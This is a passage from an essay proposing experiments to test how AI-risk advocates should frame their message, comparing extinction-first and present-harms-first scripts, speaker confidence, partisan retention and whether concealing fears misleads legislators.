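The existing tests don't measure what the two sides mainly disagree about. Participants in the Social Change Lab trial read about extinction, so the trial couldn't test Soares's claim about the speaker's manner. Researchers could film one person giving the same warning twice, once confidently and once apologetically, and show each version to a random half of the participants. If the confident version did no better, Soares's advice would be much less convincing.

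A second experiment would randomly assign Republicans and Democrats to hear about extinction first, to hear about present harms first and extinction a minute later, or to hear only about present harms. A week later, some people in each group would read an opponent's article revealing that the organization mainly fears extinction and takes effective altruist money. The researchers would then ask everyone to sign a petition for government tests of dangerous models.

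Suppose a message recruits a share a of its audience, and a share s of those recruits still help after the article appears. Starting with present harms produces more lasting support when:

a(present) × s(present) > a(extinction) × s(extinction)

Suppose, for illustration, that a message about present harms recruited 20% of listeners, while one about extinction recruited 8% and kept 90% of them. The present-harms message would have to keep more than 36% of its recruits (7.2 divided by 20) to retain more people overall. The message tests give a rough idea of which message has the larger a, but nobody has measured s for either. The script that mentions extinction a minute later might combine a high a with a high s, since its listeners would learn nothing new about the goal from the article.

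The experiment should also record results separately for each party. A message that kept 60% of its Democratic recruits and 10% of its Republican ones could look good on average and still fail to win the votes a bill needs from both parties in the Senate. It would help to randomize whether the petition addressed the concern that opened the message, for example by including rules for children's chatbots. If people left mainly when the petition didn't address that concern, the problem would be the policy rather than the order of the sentences.

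Even if a petition about present harms collected far more signatures, that wouldn't fully answer Leahy and Alfour. They argue that advocates who keep quiet about their fears distort what everyone else can learn about expert opinion, and comparing two petitions wouldn't measure that harm. Researchers could look for it by asking legislators' staff what they think AI safety groups fear most, then asking the groups themselves in confidence. A large difference between the answers would support Leahy and Alfour.
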